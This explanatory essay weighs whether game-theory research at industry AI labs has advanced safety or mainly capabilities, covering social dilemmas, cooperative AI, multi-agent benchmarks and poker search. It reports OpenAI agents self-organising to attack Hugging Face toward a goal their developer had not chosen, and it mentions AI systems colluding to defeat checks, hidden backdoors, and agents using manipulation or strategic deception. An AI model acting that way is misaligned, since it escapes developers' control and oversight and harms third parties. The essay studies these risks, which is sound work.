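# Has game-theory research in industry AI labs advanced AI safety, or mainly capabilities?

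## What the labs' game-theory teams study, and what is in dispute

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Auctions and arms races are games in this sense, as is chess. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have employed researchers who apply game theory to artificial intelligence (AI). They have trained programs to play poker, bargain and share resources. Researchers have also used ideas from game theory to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. People who follow the field disagree about whether this work has made AI safer or mainly made it more capable.

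### A game in numbers

The usual first example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
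| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets one more point by defecting in either case, and the same is true for B, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own, because a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Both players would do better if they both cooperated, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could then go from 2 to 3 by defecting.

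The payoffs in the four cells add up to 4, 3, 3 and 2. Because the total varies, the players can gain or lose together, and the game is general-sum. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. The mathematics of zero-sum games is also much tidier. In a survey of its own work, DeepMind's game-theory team notes that researchers widely accept Nash equilibrium as the right solution for two-player zero-sum games, but treat it only as a guide when there are more players or the payoffs are general-sum (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*). Most dealings between people, companies or AI systems fall into this second group.

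### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program (an "agent") tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in the same environment. This is harder than training one agent alone because the other agents are changing too, so an action that led to a high reward early in training may lead to a low one later.

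Two such learners, each rewarded only for its own payoff in separate rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, tend to defect, for the reason shown in the table. Gemp and colleagues report a similar failure in simple models of economic competition, where agents that learned independently did not find alliances that would have benefited them. When the researchers let the agents make contracts with one another, the agents learned to find and enforce alliances.

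Self-play means training a system against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of about the right strength. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier worked on poker and negotiation games, explained its appeal and limits in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that in a two-player zero-sum game, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to pick each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it only breaks even, while playing paper every time would win every round. Brown said that outside two-player zero-sum games, such a defensive strategy is no longer useful and self-play can lead to very odd behaviour.

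Even the zero-sum guarantee depends on the learning rule. The DeepMind team showed that one popular rule can cycle forever in games with hidden information. They fixed this by adding a term to the players' payoffs and shrinking it during training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers commonly fit a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that instead use a preference game, in which two models compete to give the answer that a judge prefers. Each model's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer, minus one half. If that probability is 0.7 for the first model, the payoffs are 0.2 and −0.2, which makes the game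 zero-sum. In the simplest version, a model at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. One attraction of the method is that it can handle human preferences that run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale of scores can represent.

### Who does the research, and how far it ranges

Three groups figure most in the dispute. DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team, based in London, studies topics ranging from equilibrium theory to simulated societies, and 27 of its researchers signed the 2022 survey. Meta's researchers worked on poker and on Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. They built Cicero, the first AI to reach human-level play in Diplomacy, according to *Noam Brown*, a TEDAI speaker biography. OpenAI's multi-agent researchers, including Brown, study how agents cooperate and compete, and how to scale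 up test-time compute, the computation a system uses to work on a problem after it has been trained.

The DeepMind survey best shows the range of work the label covers. Some of that work is purely computational. A game with seven players and 21 actions each has 21<sup>7</sup>, or about 1.8 billion, possible outcomes, each with seven payoffs, so the complete table holds over 12 billion numbers. The team's ADIDAS algorithm approximated an equilibrium of a game this size without storing the table. It started with a version of the game in which players choose with a lot of randomness, then tracked the equilibrium as the randomness decreased, sampling payoffs only when it needed them.

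Many games are too large even for that. In Diplomacy, a player typically faces about 10<sup>45.8</sup> possible moves in a single movement phase. One of the team's standard tools for large games, policy-space response oracles, avoids listing the strategies. It starts with a few trained agents, tabulates how they perform against each other and computes an equilibrium of that small table. It then trains a new agent to do as well as it can against the equilibrium mixture, adds that agent to the table and repeats the process.

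Another large part of the work concerns social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma in which private advantage conflicts with the common good. The researchers usually set these games in a simulated world with space and time. In one project they gave agents different degrees of concern for how rewards were distributed across the group. Agents from mixed populations appeared to cope better with new situations than agents from uniform ones. The team also worked on mechanism design, which means writing a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a good result. One system learned to set the terms of an investment game by competing against copies of itself for the votes of human participants, who consistently preferred its terms to the baseline alternatives.

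The team also trained simulated humanoids to play football, controlling each through 56 joint torques, until they could run, get up after a fall, kick, pass and divide the work between them. In other work, the researchers recast singular value decomposition, a standard data-analysis technique, as a game between its components, because a game is easy to spread over many computers.

These projects are hard to sort into "safety" and "capabilities". Contracts and voting look useful for helping AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. Humanoid football looks like robotics. An equilibrium algorithm could serve either purpose, or neither. The mixture has persisted, and language models are now prominent in it. ML Anthology's *Gemp, Ian*, a list of publications by the survey's first author, includes a 2025 paper on evaluating large language models and a 2026 paper on general game playing.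 When Google DeepMind (2026) announced research with the online game EVE Online in August 2026, it listed cooperation, competition and negotiation at scale among the challenges for systems that learn continuously from experience.

### Three meanings of "advancing safety"

Part of the disagreement is about what "advancing safety" means. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) argues that people in the field conflate objectives they should keep separate. Critch's definitions, with one addition, give three possible meanings.

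The narrowest goal is making one model do what its developer or user wants. Critch calls this alignment and notes that the term may mean getting a system to try to do what someone wants or to succeed at it. RLHF mostly serves this goal.

A model can pass that test and still cause harm when it interacts with other AI systems. Suppose two agents that obey their owners perfectly play the game in the table above. If each owner wants the highest payoff for himself, both agents defect, and each owner gets 1 when both could have had 2. Multi-agent safety means preventing harm that arises from interactions between AI systems, and it needs its own tests. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a research fund of up to $10 million with several partners. The announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), acknowledged that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation.

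The third meaning, which Critch calls existential safety, is lowering the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad. He regards it as a special case of safety with its own problems, including scale. If AI developers and users carry out an operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic, they need to be 99.99994% sure of each operation, on average, to be even 55% sure of avoiding catastrophe.

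Research can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another. Critch scored research areas out of ten for their help to existential safety, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He gave preference learning, which studies how to learn what people want, a 1, although it is central to alignment in the narrow sense. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a 2 and interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, an 8. These are one researcher's judgements from 2020, before chatbots were in general use, and they don't prove anything about the labs' later work. But they illustrate how two people using different standards could agree on every fact about RLHF and still disagree about whether it has "advanced safety".

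### Counting the whole effect

Whichever meaning one adopts, a list of useful results is not enough to show that the research advanced safety, because the same research may also have made AI more dangerous. The test is its net contribution, which is the safety gained minus the danger added or brought forward, compared with what would have happened without the research. Suppose a team publishes a method in 2026 that helps AI agents reach agreements, and another group would have found it in 2028. The team deserves credit for two years of fewer breakdowns between agents. It also bears some responsibility for making the method available two years early to anyone who wanted a more powerful fleet of agents, for whatever purpose. After 2028, the team's paper makes little difference to either safety or danger.

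Any estimate of a paper's net contribution involves inference, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers' stated aims are easier to observe, but they don't establish what effect the work had. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) chose the name "Cooperative AI" partly because labels like "game theory" do not convey a social purpose. Their paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describes the field as resting on a "pro-social bet" and warns that skill at cooperating can help a group to shut others out. A stated aim can also combine safety with capabilities such as scalability. A Google DeepMind job advertisement from October 2025, *Research engineer, game theory & multi-agent systems*, gives the team's goal as building "safe, beneficial, and scalable multi-agent AI".

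Counting papers is no better, because fifty papers on social dilemmas that no developer uses have less effect, good or bad, than one training method used in every commercial model. A count also misses work that companies don't publish. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an account from autumn 2026, describes Brown as coy about why earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had failed. He was more open about the outcome, saying that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to pursue objectives together.

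The dispute gained some urgency in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and organised themselves into teams without being told to. It is now a practical question whether game-theory research helped to prevent such episodes, helped to make them possible, or had little to do with them.

There are three main answers to the wider question:

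- **Mainly safety.** AI systems will have to deal with one another and with people in any case, so research on how they can cooperate, of the kind that Dafoe and colleagues proposed, makes costly conflict less likely.
- **Mainly capabilities.** The research has had its largest effects through stronger reasoning and more effective teams of agents, which fits Brown's own description of multi-agent work, in The Decoder's *What comes after o1*, as "a path to even better AI reasoning".
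- **It depends on the result and its use.** The same field yields protective and dangerous results, a view close to that of Critch, who thinks most multi-agent reinforcement learning unhelpful to existential safety but sees more promise in work on cooperation between separately trained agents.

The labs' safety teams and many academics work on AI risk using methods unrelated to game theory. Whether those methods succeed is not evidence for any of the three answers. Their work is relevant to this dispute only where it uses game theory, as in proposals to have two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

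## The case for safety: learning how AI agents can cooperate

People who think this research has mainly helped safety start by distinguishing alignment from multi-agent safety. Dafoe and colleagues treat alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and the AI system that works for them, and contrast it with "horizontal" problems between parties with separate interests, each of whom may have their own AI system. If developers solved every vertical problem, the horizontal ones would remain, and AI systems would pursue their users' rivalries very efficiently. On this view, game theory is useful to safety because it studies horizontal problems.

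### How obedient agents can fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate it, the researchers gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, extra training in different driving customs. One copy learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and the other to the left, following Indian ones. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The test shows that two agents can each follow the rules they were taught and still block an ambulance, but it doesn't measure how often such failures would happen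 on real roads, because the researchers trained the incompatibility into the models.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for any other. This includes mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and most wars. One of their milder examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This suits the user, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table.

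Collusion is cooperation that we don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Safety methods that use one AI system to check another also fail if the two systems collude. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were cooperating towards a goal that OpenAI had not chosen.

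Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures. Two of them, private information and the difficulty of making believable promises, are familiar from human affairs. Competition can favour agents with bad dispositions. Networks of agents give attackers new targets, and errors can spread through them. Agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops, and several harmless systems can combine into something with dangerous abilities or goals.

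The researchers expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. But they think conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome we want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively. If they are right, developers can't wait for better models to solve these two problems.

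### What agents need in order to cooperate

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills and arrangements that help agents cooperate into four parts: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They use small games to show what each part adds.

Two agents can both do worse when one doesn't understand what the other wants. For example, researchers A and B are each deciding whether to work on problem X or problem Y. B prefers X whatever A does. A only wants to work on the same problem as B, and gets 1 point if they match, 0 if A chooses Y and B chooses X, and −0.1 if A chooses X and B chooses Y. If A doesn't know B's preference and thinks either choice equally likely, choosing X is worth 0.45 points to A on average and choosing Y is worth 0.5, so A picks Y. B picks X, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.5. If A had known B's preference, both would have chosen X and got 1 point each.

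Players sometimes need to talk even when they know each other's preferences perfectly. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 point each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0, and one who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and a cautious hunter may settle for the hare. Saying "stag" can help them coordinate on the stag, and the listener has good reason to believe it because the speaker gains nothing by lying. Talk helps less in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each can announce that they will drive straight and pretend not to have heard the other.

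When talking isn't enough, a player may need to make a binding commitment. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, A can commit to cooperating if and only if B does. With the payoffs in the earlier table, B now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate. People make such commitments with contracts and reputations. AI agents might have further options, such as letting other agents inspect how they work, though Hammond and colleagues say many of the results on this are still theoretical.

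Institutions are sets of rules that shape everyone's behaviour, from driving on one side of the road to a legal system. They can change the game itself. If a court fined every defector 2 points, a player who defected would get 1 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and −1 instead of 1 against another defector. A player who cooperated would still get 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did. For self-driving cars, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI could help to set congestion charges, or that a navigation app could route traffic better for everyone while still giving each driver a reason to use it. They cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

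Dafoe and colleagues also thought AI researchers had neglected these questions. They sorted papers on multi-agent problems by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then counted citations. In machine-learning papers, about 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Keywords are a rough guide to a paper's topic, but the result fits a field known for chess, Go and poker programs. Dafoe and colleagues also gave a reason to start early. Cooperation depends on shared conventions, which are hard to change once everyone has adopted them, so a bad convention among the first AI agents could last a long time.

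### Would more capable agents cooperate anyway?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt the research is necessary, because sufficiently clever agents might work out how to cooperate on their own. In an interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls an extreme version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. If the hypothesis is true, developers only need to make AGI safe and aligned, and it will then solve the world's cooperation problems.

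Dafoe gives several reasons to doubt it. People resemble one another, can often read one another's faces, and want a fairly limited range of things. AI systems could have stranger goals. Most people would refuse to stake a whole company on a coin toss that either doubles its value or wipes it out, but an AI system might be as willing to take the bet as to decline it. Two systems could in principle build trust by examining each other's inner workings, but a negotiator has little reason to let a rival look inside. Even a system that allowed this might have a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, that would completely change its behaviour later.

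These are arguments rather than measurements, and the similarity between many of today's AI agents weakens them. Many agents run on the same few models, so two of them may be more alike than any two people. Hammond and colleagues describe how this similarity might help agents cooperate. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. It would then cooperate, because both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, and it offers little help when the agents come from different companies.

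Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) had obtained some experimental evidence on the question. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they objected that the prisoner's dilemma reduces cooperation to a single choice, whereas in life cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions that have to be learned. They therefore built two games in which agents learned how to cooperate or defect by trial and error.

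In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long removals lasted, and measured how often the agents fired after 40 million steps of training. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when removals lasted longer.

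In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The researchers varied the distance and the size of the bonus for a joint capture. Increasing either made the wolves hunt together more often. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

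The researchers then compared agents that had a smaller neural network with agents that had a larger one, which could learn more complicated strategies. The agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack.

The explanation is that the two games differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to remove the rival it has to track and aim at a moving target. Aggression is therefore harder to learn, and extra capacity produces more of it. In Wolfpack, a wolf can catch prey alone without paying attention to its partner, but hunting together takes coordination, so cooperation is harder to learn. A table of payoffs doesn't show this difference. When the researchers matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other and averaged their scores, both games produced tables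 with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, although some versions of Wolfpack matched other classic games.

This result is useful for the safety case because it is a counterexample to the idea that capability alone brings cooperation, though it is equally a counterexample to the idea that capability brings conflict. The effect of patience is less settled. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, and in Gathering this was probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. But Hammond and colleagues cite later work in which greater patience improved cooperation. To learn how a particular change will affect a group of agents, researchers may have to test it in the situation they care about.

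*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's own summary of the study, suggested using such simulations to try out policies for systems of interacting agents, both human and artificial.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

An agent that has trained with the same partners for millions of steps may have learned their habits rather than how to cooperate. This matters for safety because agents from different companies will meet without having trained together. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*.

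Melting Pot tests how well trained agents play a game with partners they have never met. From an agent's point of view, its partners are part of the environment, so researchers can make a new test by keeping the game's rules and surroundings and changing only the partners. They trained the partners with reinforcement learning instead of designing each one by hand, and created more than 80 test scenarios on subjects such as social dilemmas, reciprocity, sharing resources and dividing up tasks. When they tested agents trained with standard methods, they found weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not revealed.

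That finding is a reason not to judge agents by how well they do with familiar partners. It would matter more if it also held for language-model agents, the kind companies now deploy.

### Do the lessons carry over to language models?

The explanation for the 2017 results may not apply to language models, because it depended on some behaviours being hard to learn from scratch. The agents in Gathering started with no knowledge and learned only by collecting apples and firing beams at each other. Their networks were also far smaller than a language model, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default. A language model has learned a great deal about bargaining, promises and revenge from human writing before it plays a game, so it may already be capable of the behaviours that were hard for the Gathering agents to learn.

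The most direct test came from a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) adapted Melting Pot's approach to language in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In Concordia, a simulated world made of text, agents describe what they are trying to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens and describes what they observe.

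The organisers built five kinds of situation. In one, friends with different tastes have to agree on a pub, and some pubs close without warning. In another, fruit merchants haggle over prices. In a third, workers decide whether to strike, knowing that a strike could raise everyone's wages but each of them can earn more today by working. In the fourth, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with time to talk between rounds.

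Twenty-five teams submitted agents. To keep the contest fair, every agent ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or organise the model's input. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final tests used 14 they had not seen. In some of these, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group and had to keep cooperation going despite a few outsiders. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the majority's customs.

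The agents did poorly, averaging 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" the organisers used for comparison, and most did about as well or worse. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents stood out mainly for their persuasion, which also has obvious harmful uses.

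Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these figures have limits. The model sometimes produced text unrelated to the situation, so a low score could reflect a weak model rather than a failure to cooperate. They tested only one model, which was small even then, so we can infer little from the contest about how well the much stronger models of 2026 cooperate. The average is also relative to a theoretical maximum, which people might not reach either.

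One result does match Melting Pot closely, even though the technology was different. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final tests, so performance in familiar situations was again a poor guide to performance in new ones. Of the lessons from the simulated worlds, this one has the best evidence of carrying over.

The GovSim benchmark points to a similar pattern of conflict. Piatti and colleagues (2024) used it to test 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, sharing a pasture and limiting industrial pollution. Each agent can gain by taking more now, but the resource collapses if the group takes too much. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues connect this to research on sequential social dilemmas, where one agent's greed often leads others to take more too.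 The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate may well be higher now. That depends on whether extra capability leads to more cooperation or more conflict in a given situation, which the 2017 experiments left open.

The case for safety is much weaker on remedies. Researchers have developed several ways to make learning agents cooperate. In one, agents learn to give part of their own rewards to others that behave helpfully. In another, called opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions partly to influence what other agents learn. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that these methods had worked only with fairly simple agents and environments, and that nobody had yet really transferred them to language-model agents or to practical use.

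Part of the difficulty is that the methods assume control over every agent. A researcher running a simulation can give all the agents the same learning algorithm or make each one dislike inequality. Rival companies developing their own agents have no obligation to do either, and one that built a more generous agent might lose business to a competitor with a tougher one. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that interventions that require all agents to use one algorithm, or that change the agents' objectives, are unlikely to help when self-interested developers build them independently.

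The research has given safety a clearer description of the problem and a way to test for it, but has not yet shown that it can fix the problem in deployed systems. Tests can still change what developers do. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation, and Google DeepMind acknowledged the same gap in June 2026 when it announced its fund for multi-agent safety. Several contributors to the 2025 report worked at Google DeepMind, so it is reasonable to infer that the research influenced the decision, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it.

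### Helping people agree

Cooperative AI also includes tools that help people cooperate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to build a system that mediates between people who disagree about politics, and tested it with thousands of participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Tantum Collins, had also co-written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

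A group, usually of five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then selects the winners in a simulated election, using a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

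The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for the machine's statements for agreement and 1.54 times as great for quality. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length.

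The machine has a real but modest advantage over ordinary participants with some training, not over professional mediators. The comparison also left out a stage that seems to matter, in which people criticise a draft. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether they simply liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine was given the criticisms and another wasn't. Groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had been given the criticisms.

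The groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger one's, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The score rises whenever members of the minority join the majority, and support for the majority position did grow. The researchers found that the revised statements gave prominent space to minority criticisms, so the machine was not just repeating the majority's view. But a higher score doesn't show that the group found a better answer.

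Others have raised doubts about what the machine leaves out. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that relatively little empirical work has examined whether language models are effective at such tasks.

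From a game-theory perspective, the largest gap in the Habermas Machine experiments is that they did not set out to solve the problem of strategic deception. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be ready to contribute in good faith. People in their experiments had little to gain from bad faith, since no law or payment depended on the statement. In a negotiation over wages or territory, a participant could exaggerate his position, or have his AI agent do so, to pull the statement towards what he wants. Dafoe and colleagues had identified this incentive to deceive as the fundamental problem of communication between parties whose interests conflict.

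## The case for capabilities: from poker and self-play to reasoning models

People who think this research has mainly made AI more capable can point to the hopes of some of DeepMind's own researchers. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) suggested that agents that compete and cooperate could set one another ever harder problems, which might be a route to general intelligence.

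### Opponents as a supply of problems

In their 2019 paper, Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many different and complex environments. An agent that has mastered its environment has nothing left to learn from it, so researchers who want more intelligent agents have to keep building new environments. This is slow work, much like designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

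They illustrate it with a one-player game on a Go board, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the rules hardly change, but the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years without exhausting it.

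An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another. When one player finds a better strategy, the other's old strategy stops working, and the second player's attempts to adapt challenge the first in turn. Nobody has to design these challenges or tell either player to explore.

Leibo and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and described how it can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep adapting to each other cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without learning anything new. A system trained by self-play can also forget how to beat its earlier versions, so old strategies start to work against it again. Developers usually prevent this by training it against a large, varied set of those versions. The paper's best examples of sustained progress are programs for Go and chess, which are both two-player, zero-sum games.

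According to the paper, cooperation also creates challenges of this kind, because a group has to find ways to stay together. Those who argue that game theory has advanced safety count research on social dilemmas as safety work, but here the same research is part of a programme for building more intelligent agents. The paper also cites a theory that human intelligence grew mainly because people needed to manipulate one another to rise in a social hierarchy. An AI system that became intelligent in a similar way might also be good at manipulation.

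Six months later, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) cited the idea and used its new term, "autocurricula", in the title. But a citation doesn't show that the idea made commercial AI more capable. The best-documented case of game-theory research doing so begins with poker.

### How search during play beat the professionals

In 2015 Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands of two-player poker, with $120,000 in prize money to keep the professionals trying. Their program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*. A big blind is the amount one player must put into the pot at the start of a hand.

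Poker programs of that time did most of their computation before the match. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to work through, so researchers solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, the program looked up its moves in the resulting strategy, called a blueprint. If an opponent bet $101 and the blueprint covered only bets of $100, the program responded as if the bet had been $100. Research groups competed each year by building bigger blueprints.

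A program can improve its strategy by computing during the hand. Once play has reached a certain point, it can ignore the lines of play that didn't happen and work out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, called the subgame. Chess programs do this, but it is risky in poker because a player can't see the opponent's cards, and the best strategy for the subgame may depend on parts of the game that the players never reached.

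*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a coin toss. Ann sees how the coin lands, and Bob doesn't. Ann can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents on average if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can keep it and make Bob guess how it landed, losing $1 if he is right and winning $1 if he is wrong.

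If Bob always guesses heads, Ann sells when the coin is heads and makes him guess when it is tails, and she earns 75 cents on average. If he always guesses tails, she earns 25 cents. He does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time, which brings her average down to zero. If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails is the side worth selling, Bob should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing game is unchanged. So to guess well, he has to know what Ann gave up by not selling.

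Brown and Sandholm built on a method that deals with this by adding an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame, where the opponent can either play on or take the amount she would have won against the blueprint. The program looks for its best strategy in this altered subgame. It could always go back to the blueprint, so the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one. Their refinement also takes account of what the opponent passed up on the way to the subgame, like Ann's chance to sell. If she would have done better elsewhere with a certain hand, the program needn't defend so carefully against that hand. Their most successful versions estimated these amounts, which gave up the strict guarantee but worked better in practice.

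The program can repeat the procedure as the hand goes on and work out a new response to a $101 bet instead of rounding the bet down. This is nested subgame solving, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls it the key breakthrough behind Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon team's next program. Libratus still used a precomputed strategy for the first half of each hand, because solving from that stage to the end in real time took too much computation. In 2017 Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, as Brown recounts in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk on the project.

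Two matches with different programs are not a controlled test of search. Brown and Sandholm ran controlled tests on smaller forms of poker. They measured how much more a perfect opponent could win against each strategy than against an ideal one, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower numbers are better. In the smallest game they got these results with blueprints that sorted the situations after the first shared cards into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups:

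| | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint alone** | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| **Blueprint with the full search method** | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Search made the crudest blueprint almost as hard to exploit as one with 150 times as many groups and no search. In all three games tested, the full method cut exploitability by a factor of four to nine. These figures measure worst-case losses in simplified games, so they don't show how much search added against human professionals.

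Brown drew a much broader conclusion in his Latent Space interview. He said that letting a program think before acting had been worth as much as making it 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. He was summing up years of work on poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, not reporting a single experiment. His belief in the value of letting programs think influenced what he did next.

### From poker to o1

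After Libratus, Brown worked on Pluribus, which extended the work to poker tables with more than two players. At Meta, he then helped to build Cicero, the Diplomacy program. He began by treating Diplomacy like poker and looking for an unbeatable strategy. This failed because a Diplomacy player has to work with others, so the team turned to predicting how the other players would behave. The method had therefore already changed a good deal between Pluribus and Cicero, though computing before each move still helped.

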